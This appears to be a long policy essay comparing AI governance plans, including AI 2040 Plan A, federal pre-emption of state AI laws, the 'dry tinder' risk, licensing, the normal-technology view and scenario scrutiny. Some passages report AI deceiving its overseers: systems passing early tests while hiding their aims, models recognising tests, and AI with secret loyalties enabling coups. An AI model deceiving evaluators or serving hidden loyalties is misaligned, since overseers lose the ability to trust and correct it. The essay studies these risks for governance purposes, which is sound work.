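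People disagree about how well *AI 2040: Plan A* would work if it were only partly adopted. In this scenario from the research group AI Futures Project, the United States and China agree to slow AI down so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of around 2030. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers the plan "reasonably robust to partial or lower-quality implementation" (quoted in TheZvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*). He thinks that verification and very strong transparency, which form the plan's core, would help a lot even without the rest, and that a poor version could develop into a better one.

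Critics of pauses argue that a half-successful moratorium is worse than none, because the careful countries stop and lose their lead, and with it the chance to build defences against dangerous AI that others develop. This assumes the careful countries could have made their own AI safe. If they couldn't, they gave up much less by stopping.

A member of the Plan A team partly agrees with the critics. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* says that a slowdown can leave the world worse off if it starts too early or governments run it badly, because it uses up political will and careful developers' lead. The writer still expects a crude slowdown to be better than nothing, but does not call it robustly good.

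Greenblatt seems to have in mind a partial version that keeps the inspections, while the critics seem to imagine a ban that binds only those who obey it. A version that keeps the transparency but drops the inspections could be worse still. Plan A would have companies publish their training code and algorithms, and *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates that secret projects could then use about 38 per cent of all progress in AI capabilities, compared with 7 per cent under strict secrecy. Without inspectors to find those projects, the openness would help cheats. Greenblatt's claim is plausible for versions that keep the core, but negotiators may give up intrusive inspections first.

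### Replacing state AI laws with a federal rule

American lawmakers are debating a bargain in which Congress would set national duties for AI developers and, in return, override state AI laws, which is known as pre-emption. If the bargain is only partly adopted, states could lose their laws while the national duties turn out weak or are never enacted.

Early attempts to override state AI laws offered states little in exchange. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December, President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress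 to override state laws on the liability of AI developers without creating a new regulator, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026).

No federal statute has yet overridden the state laws, but Colorado and Utah have already retreated without getting a federal rule in return. Colorado rewrote its 2024 AI Act in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the new version relies on notices and, in EPIC's view, removes many important safety and testing requirements. In Utah, a bill requiring safety plans and incident reports died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

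A House draft in June proposed to override state laws for three years. A safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, objected to such a clause at a debate in December, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). If METR's time horizon doubled every four months, it would grow 512-fold in three years. At the slower long-run rate of one doubling every 196 days, it would grow about 48-fold.

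The FRONTIER Act, whose first sponsors in July included two Republicans and a Democrat, has more substance. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reporting among the Act's duties. California's and New York's laws don't require audits, so people there might gain some protection. But the original bill would bar states from imposing new substantive duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, so states could not add stronger ones if the federal duties proved weak.

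The bill is changing. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and on 19 November Representative Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-author, published an outline that would override only weaker state laws. As of 1 December, she had not released the full text and her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not signed on, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). President Trump could also veto the bill. In June, Jung (2026) argued in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that pre-emption would need support from both parties.

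Full pre-emption leaves people with only the federal law's protection, while Trahan's "floor" leaves them with the stronger of the state and federal protections. If a state's law scores 6 for strength and the federal law scores 4, people get 4 under full pre-emption and 6 under the floor. If lobbyists then reduce the federal law to 1, people get 1 under full pre-emption but still get 6 under the floor. The floor therefore makes partial adoption much less dangerous.

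Companies would still have to follow different rules in different states, which is what they wanted to avoid. Matt Schruers, head of the technology trade group CCIA, argues that inconsistent rules are especially costly for small businesses. Broadband Breakfast cites CCIA's estimate that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but the figure depends on the group's own assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI. Someone would also have to decide which law is stronger when, say, a state requires more frequent audits but accepts less independent auditors.

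### The "dry tinder" objection

If a slowdown collapses, the world may be in more danger than before it began. Tom Davidson calls this danger "dry tinder" in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. Under Plan A, the United States and China hold back AI software from about 2030 but keep building data centres, partly so that developers have enough computing power for safer, less efficient methods. If the deal ends, anyone who controls those computers can use them for rapid development. Davidson worries that this could lead to an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems and progress accelerates.

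In Plan A, computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Davidson assumes that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year without this growth would then take about 15 days in 2033 (5² = 25 times faster) and 14 hours in 2040 (5⁴ = 625 times faster). More companies and countries would also be able to start one, and each might be tempted to move first for fear of the others.

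These figures are very uncertain. AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* estimates that cutting computing power tenfold would slow an explosion sixfold, with an 80 per cent interval from 3.5 to 8. If the same relationship holds when computing power increases, that interval implies a speed-up by 2040 of between 150 and about 4,100 times. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that more chips cannot shorten some parts of research, such as waiting a week for an experiment to give a result. If such waiting made up a tenth of the original year, the explosion would take at least 36 days, so the speed-up could not exceed tenfold. Davidson's figures may well be too high, but even a tenfold speed-up would leave governments very little time to react.

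How much the risk of a breakdown matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without the deal. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* puts the chance of a great future at 95 per cent with ten years of a well-run Plan A, 50 per cent with ten years of a crude slowdown and 20 per cent with no slowdown. It also cites a co-author's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50 per cent chance of breaking down or degrading significantly within ten years. Suppose the first two figures apply only if the deal lasts, and a broken deal leaves no chance of a great future. The well-run plan would still give a 47.5 per cent chance and the crude one 25 per cent, both higher than the 20 per cent with no slowdown.

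Someone who thinks AI has a 90 per cent chance of going well without any slowdown should reach a different conclusion. Even the well-run plan then improves on that only if a broken deal still leaves more than an 85 per cent chance (0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 85 = 90). Davidson likewise says that dry tinder is a small drawback for people who expect a catastrophe anyway, but a large one for people who think AI would probably go well.

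### The reply, and a limit on computing power

The Plan A team proposes mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would put its own in Canada. Each side's chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the other side to keep working. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* explains that each country could destroy its own data centres as it left if the deal broke down. Both would then rely on an agreed reserve of computers that roughly reflected the balance of power before the deal.

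Davidson doubts that this would work. Detecting a violation or destroying the computers might take days, which could be too long. His main worry is that the other side would choose not to act. If the United States cheated, China could carry out the threat, and both countries would lose their data centres, or it could join the race and keep its own. Under nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation stops each side from attacking, but here it would stop China from carrying out the attack that the plan relies on. The two countries would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy.

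Davidson suggests that, as the stock of computing power grows, highly reliable AI systems could launch the strikes without human approval. That would make the threat more credible, but it would remove the safeguard of requiring several people's consent, and a false alarm could wreck two economies.

Governments could instead limit computing power and let software improve slowly. That would leave much less computing power to fuel a burst of AI progress if the plan collapsed, and the AI Futures Project accepts that this version would be easier to enforce and is worth exploring. The main drawback is that progress through computing power is probably safer. A shortage of chips pushes developers away from large models that reason in readable text and towards smaller models whose reasoning people cannot read. Software also leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do. Davidson leans towards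 starting with the limit on chips, but he isn't sure, and he remains sympathetic to Plan A overall.

### How long agreements last

A 50 per cent chance of failure within ten years corresponds to about 6.7 per cent a year if the risk is constant. At that rate, an agreement has an 81 per cent chance of lasting three years and a 25 per cent chance of lasting twenty.

New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, entered into force in February 2011. The two countries extended it once, and it expired in February 2026 after 15 years. It stopped working properly well before that. On-site inspections ended in March 2020 because of the pandemic, after only nine years, and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

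The Iran nuclear deal lasted a much shorter time. Iran and six world powers concluded it in July 2015 and began carrying it out in January 2016. President Trump withdrew the United States 28 months later, in May 2018. Iran had put most of its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, into monitored storage instead of destroying them. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, compared with the deal's limit of 3.67 per cent. This is a reasonable historical parallel to dry tinder, because Iran still had much of the equipment and all of the knowledge when the deal failed.

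Two cases cannot establish a base rate, and other agreements have lasted longer. The treaty that banned American and Russian intermediate-range missiles lasted 31 years. An AI agreement might be less stable than any of these, because breaking it could bring a decisive advantage within months. It might also be more stable, if leaders came to fear AI as much as nuclear war. The AI Futures Project itself asks for more serious research on base rates. For now, an advocate of a ten-year slowdown should be able to explain what happens if it ends in year three.

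### Powers to license, monitor and centralise AI

A plan can last for decades and still do harm if people misuse the powers it creates. An official who licenses AI developers can favour friends and punish critics, and large companies can lobby for licence conditions that only they can meet.

Export licences for AI chips already attract heavy lobbying. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, the Trump administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 225,000 for Tencent and Alibaba, which the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies. The manufacturers had not delivered any of these chips by May, and Nvidia later said it had stopped sending H200s to China. Advocates of a plan that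 relies on licences have to expect similar pressure, though this case doesn't prove that anyone abused the licensing power.

Monitoring also creates other dangers, because inspectors who can see what people run on large computers may learn trade secrets or watch political opponents. The writer Ramez Naam, whom TheZvi quotes, says that Plan A's restrictions violate at least the spirit of the American constitution's protections for free speech and against unreasonable searches. He accepts that the plan is intended to prevent authoritarianism, but still calls it "a recipe for authoritarianism". He does favour third-party audits and more transparency.

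Centralising AI in one national project could be more dangerous still. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that people who seize power have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate. AI systems that could do those jobs would remove that check. The paper describes three ways AI could enable a coup. A leader could staff the government or army with AI systems loyal only to him, someone could build secret loyalties into systems that others trust, or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself.

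To counter these dangers, it proposes that developers train models to refuse to help anyone seize power, including heads of government and the developers' own executives. Independent experts would check models for secret loyalties, and several institutions would share access to the strongest systems. Plan A uses some similar protections. Open research would make it easier for new companies to compete, and *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that this openness would let national regulators coordinate without a single global authority.

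Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, points out that a country has little selfish reason to trigger a pause that halts everybody's AI, including its own, but much more reason if it can cut off its enemies and exempt itself. An audit law can apply the same principle by not letting regulators exempt the government's own AI projects.

Leaving AI unregulated can also concentrate power. In TheZvi's collection, Buterin says that many critics of Plan A ignore how much power superintelligence itself would concentrate. A company that owned AI better than people at every task could dominate its competitors, and perhaps its government, even without a licensing office. TheZvi similarly accuses Naam of comparing Plan A with a future in which AI develops at full speed and nothing goes seriously wrong.

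This reply depends on how capable AI becomes. Buterin says he would side with the critics if he were confident that AI was a normal technology, but he doesn't know whether it is. The reply also doesn't justify every power, because a badly designed regulator could make matters worse even in a world with superintelligence. A planner can test each power by imagining it in the hands of the politician they trust least, then asking who could stop that person from misusing it. They can also ask who could stop the head of the largest AI company from misusing power if there were no plan.

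### What a government can undo

Only some parts of Plan A can be reversed, although Rodriguez and Cox describe it as a decade of caution that includes "keeping the whole thing reversible". A government can repeal a reporting duty or let an audit law expire, though the auditors may lobby to keep it. The government will be much more reluctant to scrap data centres worth trillions of dollars. Nobody can withdraw an algorithm or model weights once people around the world have copied them.

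Davidson uses this difference to argue for limiting chips first. If that turns out to be a mistake, governments can build more data centres later, though it will take time. But if they build first and then find they can't verify the deal, they will have to destroy some of the most valuable property in the world.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this flexibility can matter. Suppose the better route scores 10 and the worse one 4, and that governments learn which is better only after they start. They can switch from limiting chips to building them, which lowers the score by 1, but they cannot switch from building to limiting. If *p* is the probability that building is better, building first has an expected score of 10*p* + 4(1 − *p*), and limiting first has 10(1 − *p*) + 9*p*. Building first has the higher expected score only if *p* is above 6/7 (about 86 per cent). Limiting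 first loses much of its advantage if governments are slow to notice their mistake or if chip factories take many years to build.

Some measures are useful because they are hard to undo. Anthropic could drop its pledge to pause by issuing a new version of its own policy, so competitors had little reason to rely on it. A country makes a far more convincing promise by putting its data centres within a rival's reach. Rules against using AI to seize power also need to be hard to repeal, since the person in office may be the one who most wants to remove them.

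Drafters can therefore treat limits on power differently from grants of power. A ban on secret loyalties in government AI could require a two-thirds majority to repeal, while the authority to license developers could expire every five years unless the legislature renewed it. Technical details such as compute thresholds should stay easy to change.

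## Would people with other views of AI risk also want the plan?

A plan can work in every scenario it is tested against and still appeal only to people who share its authors' outlook. For example, CFG's *AI Preparedness* proposes twenty policies for Europe that each performed well in all five of its scenarios. The policies are meant to strengthen Europe's strategic position, so an American official could accept the whole analysis without wanting any of them.

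Those twenty policies are robust across events because they do acceptably well however AI develops. To be robust across beliefs and values, a plan has to be acceptable to people who disagree about AI itself. Some disagreements are about facts, such as how hard alignment is (making AI systems reliably do what their designers intend). A planner can add these to a table of scores as extra futures. Other disagreements are about what matters, and they change the scores themselves. Two officials may agree that a national AI project would halve the risk of an accident and double the president's power over the economy, yet one gives the project 5 points and the other gives it -5, a difference that more research on AI would not remove.

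An advocate has practical reasons to consult people from other camps. Those people may have noticed a false premise in the plan, and they may form the next government. A rule that only one camp wants may not last much longer than that camp's time in power.

### Theories of victory

People often disagree about a rule because they disagree about what it should lead to. In 2024 Convergence Analysis urged advocates to state the outcome they want openly as a "theory of victory", a term from military strategy. Such a theory combines an endgame, a stable state in which the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI is negligible, with a credible strategy for reaching it.

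An endgame should be expected to last for hundreds or thousands of years, and it should leave humanity free to change its mind about AI. A strategy has to be plausible, which rules out persuading every company to stop voluntarily and at once. It also has to include actions for people to take, so hoping for an unforeseen technical barrier doesn't count.

The long time span matters because small risks add up. If the risk of catastrophe is 1 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding one for a century is about 37 per cent (0.99¹⁰⁰), and for three centuries about 5 per cent. At 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding one for three centuries is about 74 per cent.

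Convergence Analysis discusses three theories without choosing between them. Under a moratorium, countries would jointly keep AI below some threshold indefinitely, which would take unprecedented cooperation. An "AI Leviathan" would be a single well-controlled AI system, or an agency equipped with AI, that could stop dangerous projects everywhere. A mistake in its design could be permanent. Under defensive acceleration, developers would prioritise technologies that protect people, so that defence stayed ahead of attack. Companies have weak incentives to do this, and it is hard to predict which inventions will favour defenders.

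People had a similar argument about nuclear weapons. Soon after the bombing of Hiroshima, the philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested that the United States use its temporary monopoly to force other countries to disarm, if necessary by fighting one or two short wars. Albert Einstein rejected preventive war and called for a world government. Neither proposal succeeded, and the nuclear powers relied on deterrence instead. Convergence Analysis considers deterrence inadequate because it works only if leaders behave rationally. But deterrence has lasted for decades, so a sceptic could reasonably ask whether a plan must offer a permanent solution to be worth supporting.

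Even people who worry about the same catastrophe may have different theories of victory. In its 2022 survey, Rethink Priorities asked respondents about their theories of victory, their estimates of the risk, and when they expected transformative AI to arrive. It restricted how the results could be shared, so public debate could not draw on them freely.

### What different visions have in common

Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues wrote *Strategic Visions in AI Governance* for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. It compares nine strategic visions, or general views of how the world could reach powerful AI safely. The visions differ in how far governments get involved, how centralised AI development is, and how the great powers deal with each other. Each is rated red, yellow or green for its feasibility and for its effect on three dangers: misaligned AI systems taking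 over, competition over AI leading to war, and a small group using AI to concentrate power. Delaney and colleagues call these ratings subjective.

They then ask which policy objectives each vision would favour. Better cybersecurity at AI developers is desirable under almost all of them. If a country wants to build superintelligence first, a thief can wipe out its lead by copying the model. If countries agree to a treaty, a stolen model gives anyone who cheats a head start on a secret project. A company that only wants to sell a safe product can't control how people use a stolen copy.

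Deterrence by sabotage is a partial exception, because it requires security good enough to keep models away from criminals and terrorists but weak enough for rival states to see each other's progress and interfere with it. Security is also less useful to someone who wants developers to publish their best models anyway.

By contrast, a larger American lead over China helps if the plan is for the United States to reach powerful AI first and use its lead to work on safety, but it is much less useful, and may do harm, if the plan is to preserve a balance of power.

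Parikh's shorter list in *Five plans for navigating the intelligence explosion* helps explain such differences because it includes the conditions under which each plan might work.

| Plan | What happens | Conditions that favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | One country gets far ahead and uses the time to make AI safe | A large lead or AI that is easy to control; secrets that don't leak; a leader more benevolent than its rivals |
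| Relinquishment | Developers pause until safety research catches up | AI that is very hard to control; clear triggers; few chances to cheat; a safe way to end the pause |
| Immunization | Society builds defences against AI-enabled attacks | Defences that improve faster than attacks; gradual progress |
| Standardization | International inspectors enforce common rules | Several countries near the frontier; enforcement that still works if one of them jumps ahead |
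| Coproduction | Countries build powerful AI together | Progress that needs huge investment; no uncooperative country with a large lead; affordable security |

An American lead clearly serves dominance. It might also make a pause easier to arrange, since the leading country could stop without immediately falling behind. But it would hinder standardization or coproduction if the United States would rather use its lead than cooperate.

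Parikh doubts that many good intermediate goals are compatible with one another, because the value of a policy often depends on the wider plan. Developer security is an exception, but a single exception doesn't refute the general point. The plans also overlap more than the table suggests. For example, a pause could be a step towards an inspection regime, and a dominant group of allies could build AI together.

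### How hard is alignment, and how soon will it matter?

Beliefs about alignment and timing strongly influence which plan a person prefers. Comparing three broad strategies shows how. In cooperative development, governments regulate AI companies and help careful ones build protective technology. In a bid for strategic advantage, the United States and its allies race ahead, probably by taking control of the leading companies. In a global moratorium, countries stop frontier development together.

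If alignment is easy and powerful AI is twenty years away, cooperative development looks best, because regulators have time to learn, no single government gains enormous power, and people get the benefits of AI. If alignment is easy but powerful AI is less than five years away, new institutions may not be ready in time. That strengthens the case for racing, especially for someone who thinks cooperation with rivals is unlikely. If alignment is very hard and powerful AI is close, a moratorium has the strongest case, because nobody could control the result, whoever won the race. If alignment is very hard but there are decades to work on it, cooperative development may be enough.

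The choice between a race and a moratorium is hardest when alignment is moderately difficult and only a few years remain. Researchers might have methods that usually work but be unable to tell an aligned system from one that hides its aims. Sensible people could then favour either option.

Someone who is unsure might start with the strategy that is easiest to leave. A government can tighten cooperative regulation into a moratorium, but after several years of racing, it will struggle to persuade its rivals to trust it. This favours starting with cooperative development, except on the shortest timelines, where there may be no time to switch.

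*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a comparison from MIRI, reaches a firmer conclusion. It argues that the default course of AI development has an unacceptably high chance of ending in human extinction. It describes four scenarios and rates the danger in each. "Lock-in" means the world gets stuck with harmful values or institutions, such as a stable global dictatorship.

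| Scenario | What happens | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Countries build the means to stop dangerous AI work, and later use them | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | The United States races to control AI development worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | Companies lead, and governments intervene little | High | High | Medium | Medium |
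| Threat of sabotage | Countries slow each other down by threatening to interfere | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings make the halt look robust to different views of AI risk. If someone who thinks alignment is easy changed every entry in the loss-of-control column to "low", the halt would still rate at least as well as the alternatives in every other column.

But the table's columns cover only dangers. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that a halt would be hard to implement and would delay the benefits of AI, and someone who expects AI to cure diseases may care more about that delay than about anything in the table. People who see slowdown plans as a path to authoritarianism would also rate the danger of lock-in under a halt as high. The ratings come from researchers who favour a halt, and apply to a halt that works.

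### The case for treating AI as normal technology

Many people doubt that superintelligence is near, or that it would escape human control if it came. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give probably the most developed version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They expect people to keep control of AI, as with other powerful technologies. They also expect AI to change the economy slowly, because companies have to build products, reorganise work and deal with regulation before a new ability has much effect.

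Narayanan and Kapoor worry about terrorism, cyberattacks, mass surveillance, job losses, inequality and the erosion of democracy, all of which come from people and organisations using AI for their own ends. If AI is normal technology, these dangers matter far more than a machine takeover.

They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could show whether it is. Similarly, in early 2025 astronomers thought the asteroid YR4 had about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements resolved the question. The risk of nuclear war is different, because further observation is unlikely to show whether a war will happen.

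The distinction is useful, but it doesn't show that a speculative risk is small, or that research will settle the question in time. If astronomers still saw a 2 per cent chance of impact a year before the date, they would want a way to deflect the asteroid.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think the risk is low, partly because an AI system has to prove itself on less important decisions before an organisation lets it make important ones. A robot that stole paperclips when told to fetch them quickly would never get control of a factory. A deceptive system might pass these early tests, and this worry is not just theoretical, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 can recognise tests. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have shown some deception, but they treat it as an engineering problem. Developers can look inside a model, as Anthropic's researchers did with Sonnet 4.5, and use other AI systems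 to help detect deception. The disagreement is largely about whether such methods would still work on a system far more capable than its overseers.

### Resilience or control of access

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to focus on resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. They oppose nonproliferation, the policy of limiting who has dangerous AI. A request for a persuasive email doesn't reveal whether the email is for marketing or fraud, so restrictions on the model will either block honest users or fail to stop criminals. Spam filters, safer browsers and staff training work against fraudulent emails whether a person or an AI wrote them.

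Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of the essay, divides resilience measures into four kinds. Some protect democratic institutions and civil society, some build the technical and policy skills that defenders need, and some help whatever course AI takes. The rest depend on AI staying under human control. So even a programme designed for uncertainty contains measures that people who don't see AI as a normal technology would reject. For example, support for open-source AI spreads power more widely if AI is normal, but could release an uncontrollable system if it isn't.

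Narayanan and Kapoor expect compromise to fail because defence against superintelligence calls for central control, while defence against people who misuse AI calls for spreading power and resources. A compromise could leave a country with too little of either. They make an exception for measures such as transparency, which they consider helpful in any case.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan set out more exactly what they would reject. They describe three marks of an extraordinary measure: it restricts people because of harms that have not yet happened, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal democratic procedures. The more of these marks a measure has, the stronger its justification has to be.

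By this standard, voluntary government testing before release is fairly mild, and it could give defenders time to prepare. Export controls on chips are also modest, but they aren't an effective way to keep dangerous abilities from spreading. Kapoor and Narayanan object to licences for AI models and to restrictions on open-weight ones. They think governments that tried to enforce nonproliferation would need more and more control over what people can build and publish.

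The slowdown plans have at least two of the three marks. *AI 2040: Plan A* and MIRI's draft treaty would restrict developers before any catastrophe, and both would burden companies and researchers who meant no harm. They could avoid the third mark if legislatures ratified a treaty in the normal way, but a slowdown imposed by emergency decree would have all three.

Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that control would work. Nuclear nonproliferation is at least partly enforceable because weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI needs no physical input that is as hard to obtain, and they estimate that open-weight models and public access leave the rest of the world at most a few months behind the frontier. If a breakthrough made training much cheaper, a country that had relied on nonproliferation would face the new dangers with few other defences.

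This is a strong argument against one country restricting its own companies, but it works less well against a treaty. The followers are only months behind because they keep developing AI, and a verified agreement would aim to stop them too. The real disagreement between the two camps is whether it could do so for long. To counter cheaper training, MIRI's treaty would ban some research, which is the kind of escalation that Kapoor and Narayanan predict.

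People can also reject their premise but accept some of their advice. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI is abnormal and that this makes it especially important not to slow down defences while adversaries improve their attacks. But it also argues that the West should keep control over the technology's direction, so the agreement about defence does not extend to who should have power over AI.

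### Are the measures that everyone accepts too weak?

People agree more easily on steps that don't demand much. On average, the experts in GovAI's 2023 survey on safety practices agreed with each of its 50 statements, but someone can agree with all 50 and still expect a catastrophe.

Agreement can also be weak because it is vague. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker et al., 2026) proposes two shared prerequisites for a good outcome: people need to keep meaningful control over their lives alongside AI, and competing powers need a security system stable enough to make that possible. These may help to start a conversation, but a supporter of deterrence and a supporter of a treaty could accept both and still disagree about the questions that matter most to them.

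Barnett and Scher object most strongly. They consider the light-touch scenario extremely unsafe and doubt that extra investment in defence would make it safe, because some technologies, such as biological weapons, seem much easier to use than to defend against. Convergence Analysis prefers measures that support several theories of victory, but concedes that if there are few or no such measures, it might be better to "go all in" on one theory or a small compatible group.

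A measure can help in every future without being enough in any of them, just as seat belts make every car journey safer but don't replace brakes. The objection relies on this distinction, which advocates often blur.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a catastrophe is 50 per cent and that each broad measure removes a tenth of the remaining risk. Four measures lower the risk to about 33 per cent (0.5 × 0.9⁴), and sixteen to about 9 per cent. A long list of weak measures can therefore reduce the risk a lot if they work independently.

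Now add a 30 per cent chance that all sixteen fail together, perhaps because each relies on people being able to correct an AI system after its release. The total risk becomes

0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 9.3 = 21.5 per cent.

Adding more measures of this kind cannot reduce the risk below 15 per cent (0.3 × 50). To get below that, a government needs a measure that still works when people cannot correct a released system.

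A sceptic who puts the original risk at 1 per cent will not be persuaded by this, because the same sixteen measures would leave a risk of only about 0.4 per cent. Sceptics can point out that drastic plans may also be insufficient. Kapoor and Narayanan think nonproliferation gains a few months at most, and Barnett and Scher themselves say that a halt is not a complete strategy. It could take decades of research before it was safe to resume development.

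### Broad measures and a prepared halt

A portfolio can combine measures that most camps accept with preparation for a drastic one. An example is Barnett and Scher's "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work, which countries would build before agreeing to use them. Barnett and Scher say it should be uncontroversial that humanity ought to be able to stop AI development if it decides to. They argue that the same means would help against terrorism and international instability, so people who don't worry about alignment could want them too.

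In the example, suppose governments have prepared a halt for cases where the broad measures fail, and that using it in time would cut the risk in those cases from 50 to 5 per cent. If they do so in half of those cases, the total risk falls from 21.5 to about 15 per cent. To bring it down to 10 per cent, they would have to act in time in about 85 per cent of them. Most of the halt's value therefore depends on whether anyone notices the danger and is willing to act, so it needs signposts and a trigger as well as equipment.

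The off switch is more controversial than Barnett and Scher suggest, because some parts of it confer power rather than just gather information. Capacity to test models, incident reports and research on how to verify an agreement would be useful to both camps, or at least a small burden on the one that turned out to be wrong. But people who fear the abuse of government power would have to live with a standing power to shut down data centres even if nobody ever used it. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of extraordinary measures to say where they would stop. Supporters of a portfolio can answer by proposing a law that states what the power covers, what evidence would activate it and when it expires.

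Some broad measures also reduce the need for a drastic one. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, which hinders attackers whether or not they use AI. Experts can look for weaknesses in the software of hospitals and power grids before criminals do. Kapoor and Narayanan note that these efforts need money, legislation and cooperation between many agencies, which the American government has been bad at organising. A resilience plan therefore depends on government action that its supporters should not take for granted.

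Open-weight release remains the hardest part of the portfolio because it is irreversible. A developer that waits can still release a model later, so it could first give defenders access for a few months while they repair their systems. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access might help in the short run, so the two camps could agree on this delay. They would disagree again if the model still looked dangerous when the delay ended and a regulator wanted to extend it.

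## What does writing or acting out the plan reveal?

A planner can answer each of the earlier questions well and still miss a problem in how the answers fit together. For example, a treaty might require inspections in its first year, but the equipment for them takes two years to build. Such problems are easier to notice when someone writes down what would happen step by step, or when a group plays the leaders and makes their decisions.

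### Asking what happens next

The written version is called scenario scrutiny, after AI Futures Project's October 2025 essay *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*. The planner writes a plausible story of a future in which the plan is in force and makes the world better. Even a one-page story is better than none. At each step of the story, she asks what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that no company or government could do better by acting differently, given what the others are doing. If one of them could, she has to change the story or explain why that actor misses the opportunity.

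Scenario scrutiny starts with one plan and uses a story to find its weak points, whereas scenario planning, such as CFG's five futures for AI, explores what might happen so that people can prepare for it.

Writing out some proposals shows that they contain very little detail. Many people like the idea of democratic, multinational development of AGI, but anyone who writes a story about how it would happen has to decide which countries vote, who pays and where the computers are. If the proposer has no answers, there isn't yet a plan to test.

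Retraining programmes for workers are more concrete, but they rest on an analogy with earlier machines, which destroyed some jobs and created others. Suppose AI can do all office work, including AI research. Office workers might move to manual jobs, or to jobs where customers want a human. The planner then has to ask whether there are enough of these jobs, and how long it will take the AI researchers, which are now also machines, to build robots that can do the manual ones. In this scenario, AI can also do the jobs that people retrain for. The example doesn't show that retraining is useless if AI spreads slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

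The goal of beating China to AGI has a different weakness, because it doesn't cover what to do after winning. The essay quotes the writer Gwern, who imagines that the United States wins, China's leader declares a national emergency, and China is a year away from its own AGI. During that year, the United States could hack the Chinese projects, threaten air strikes, sell China a licence, or simply enjoy the economic growth until China catches up. These options carry very different risks, and the goal of winning gives no basis for choosing among them.

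The essay also tests liability law, which makes AI developers pay for the harm they cause. It uses the fictional companies of *AI 2027*, the group's earlier forecast. In 2027 an American company is using an AI system to do its research 50 times faster but doesn't know whether the system is aligned. A Chinese competitor is two months behind. The American company must choose between risking loss of control of the system and giving up its lead, and the prospect of a lawsuit hardly affects that choice. Liability might still have prevented some risky products earlier, and it could work well against a different danger, such as criminals misusing a public model, because the courts would still exist to enforce it.

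Most policies are small improvements that don't claim to solve the whole problem. For such a policy, AI Futures Project suggests that the planner write down the future she expects, then add the policy to it. If the ending stays the same, she looks for a story in which the policy does matter, then asks how likely that story is and how much she had to change the original to reach it.

Passing the test is necessary but not sufficient. The essay compares it to bidding on a construction contract, where every bidder has to submit a blueprint and a budget, but submitting them doesn't entitle anyone to the job. One good story shows only that the plan could work in one plausible future. Failing to write one isn't conclusive either, since the writer may have lacked imagination, but a planner who has tried hard and still cannot write a convincing success story should be worried.

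### Trying it on a law

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, an American technology policy group, had used scenarios in a similar way before the essay appeared. He used them to "red-team" AI legislation, deliberately attacking drafts to find their weaknesses. The Illinois audit law is a convenient subject for a short invented example.

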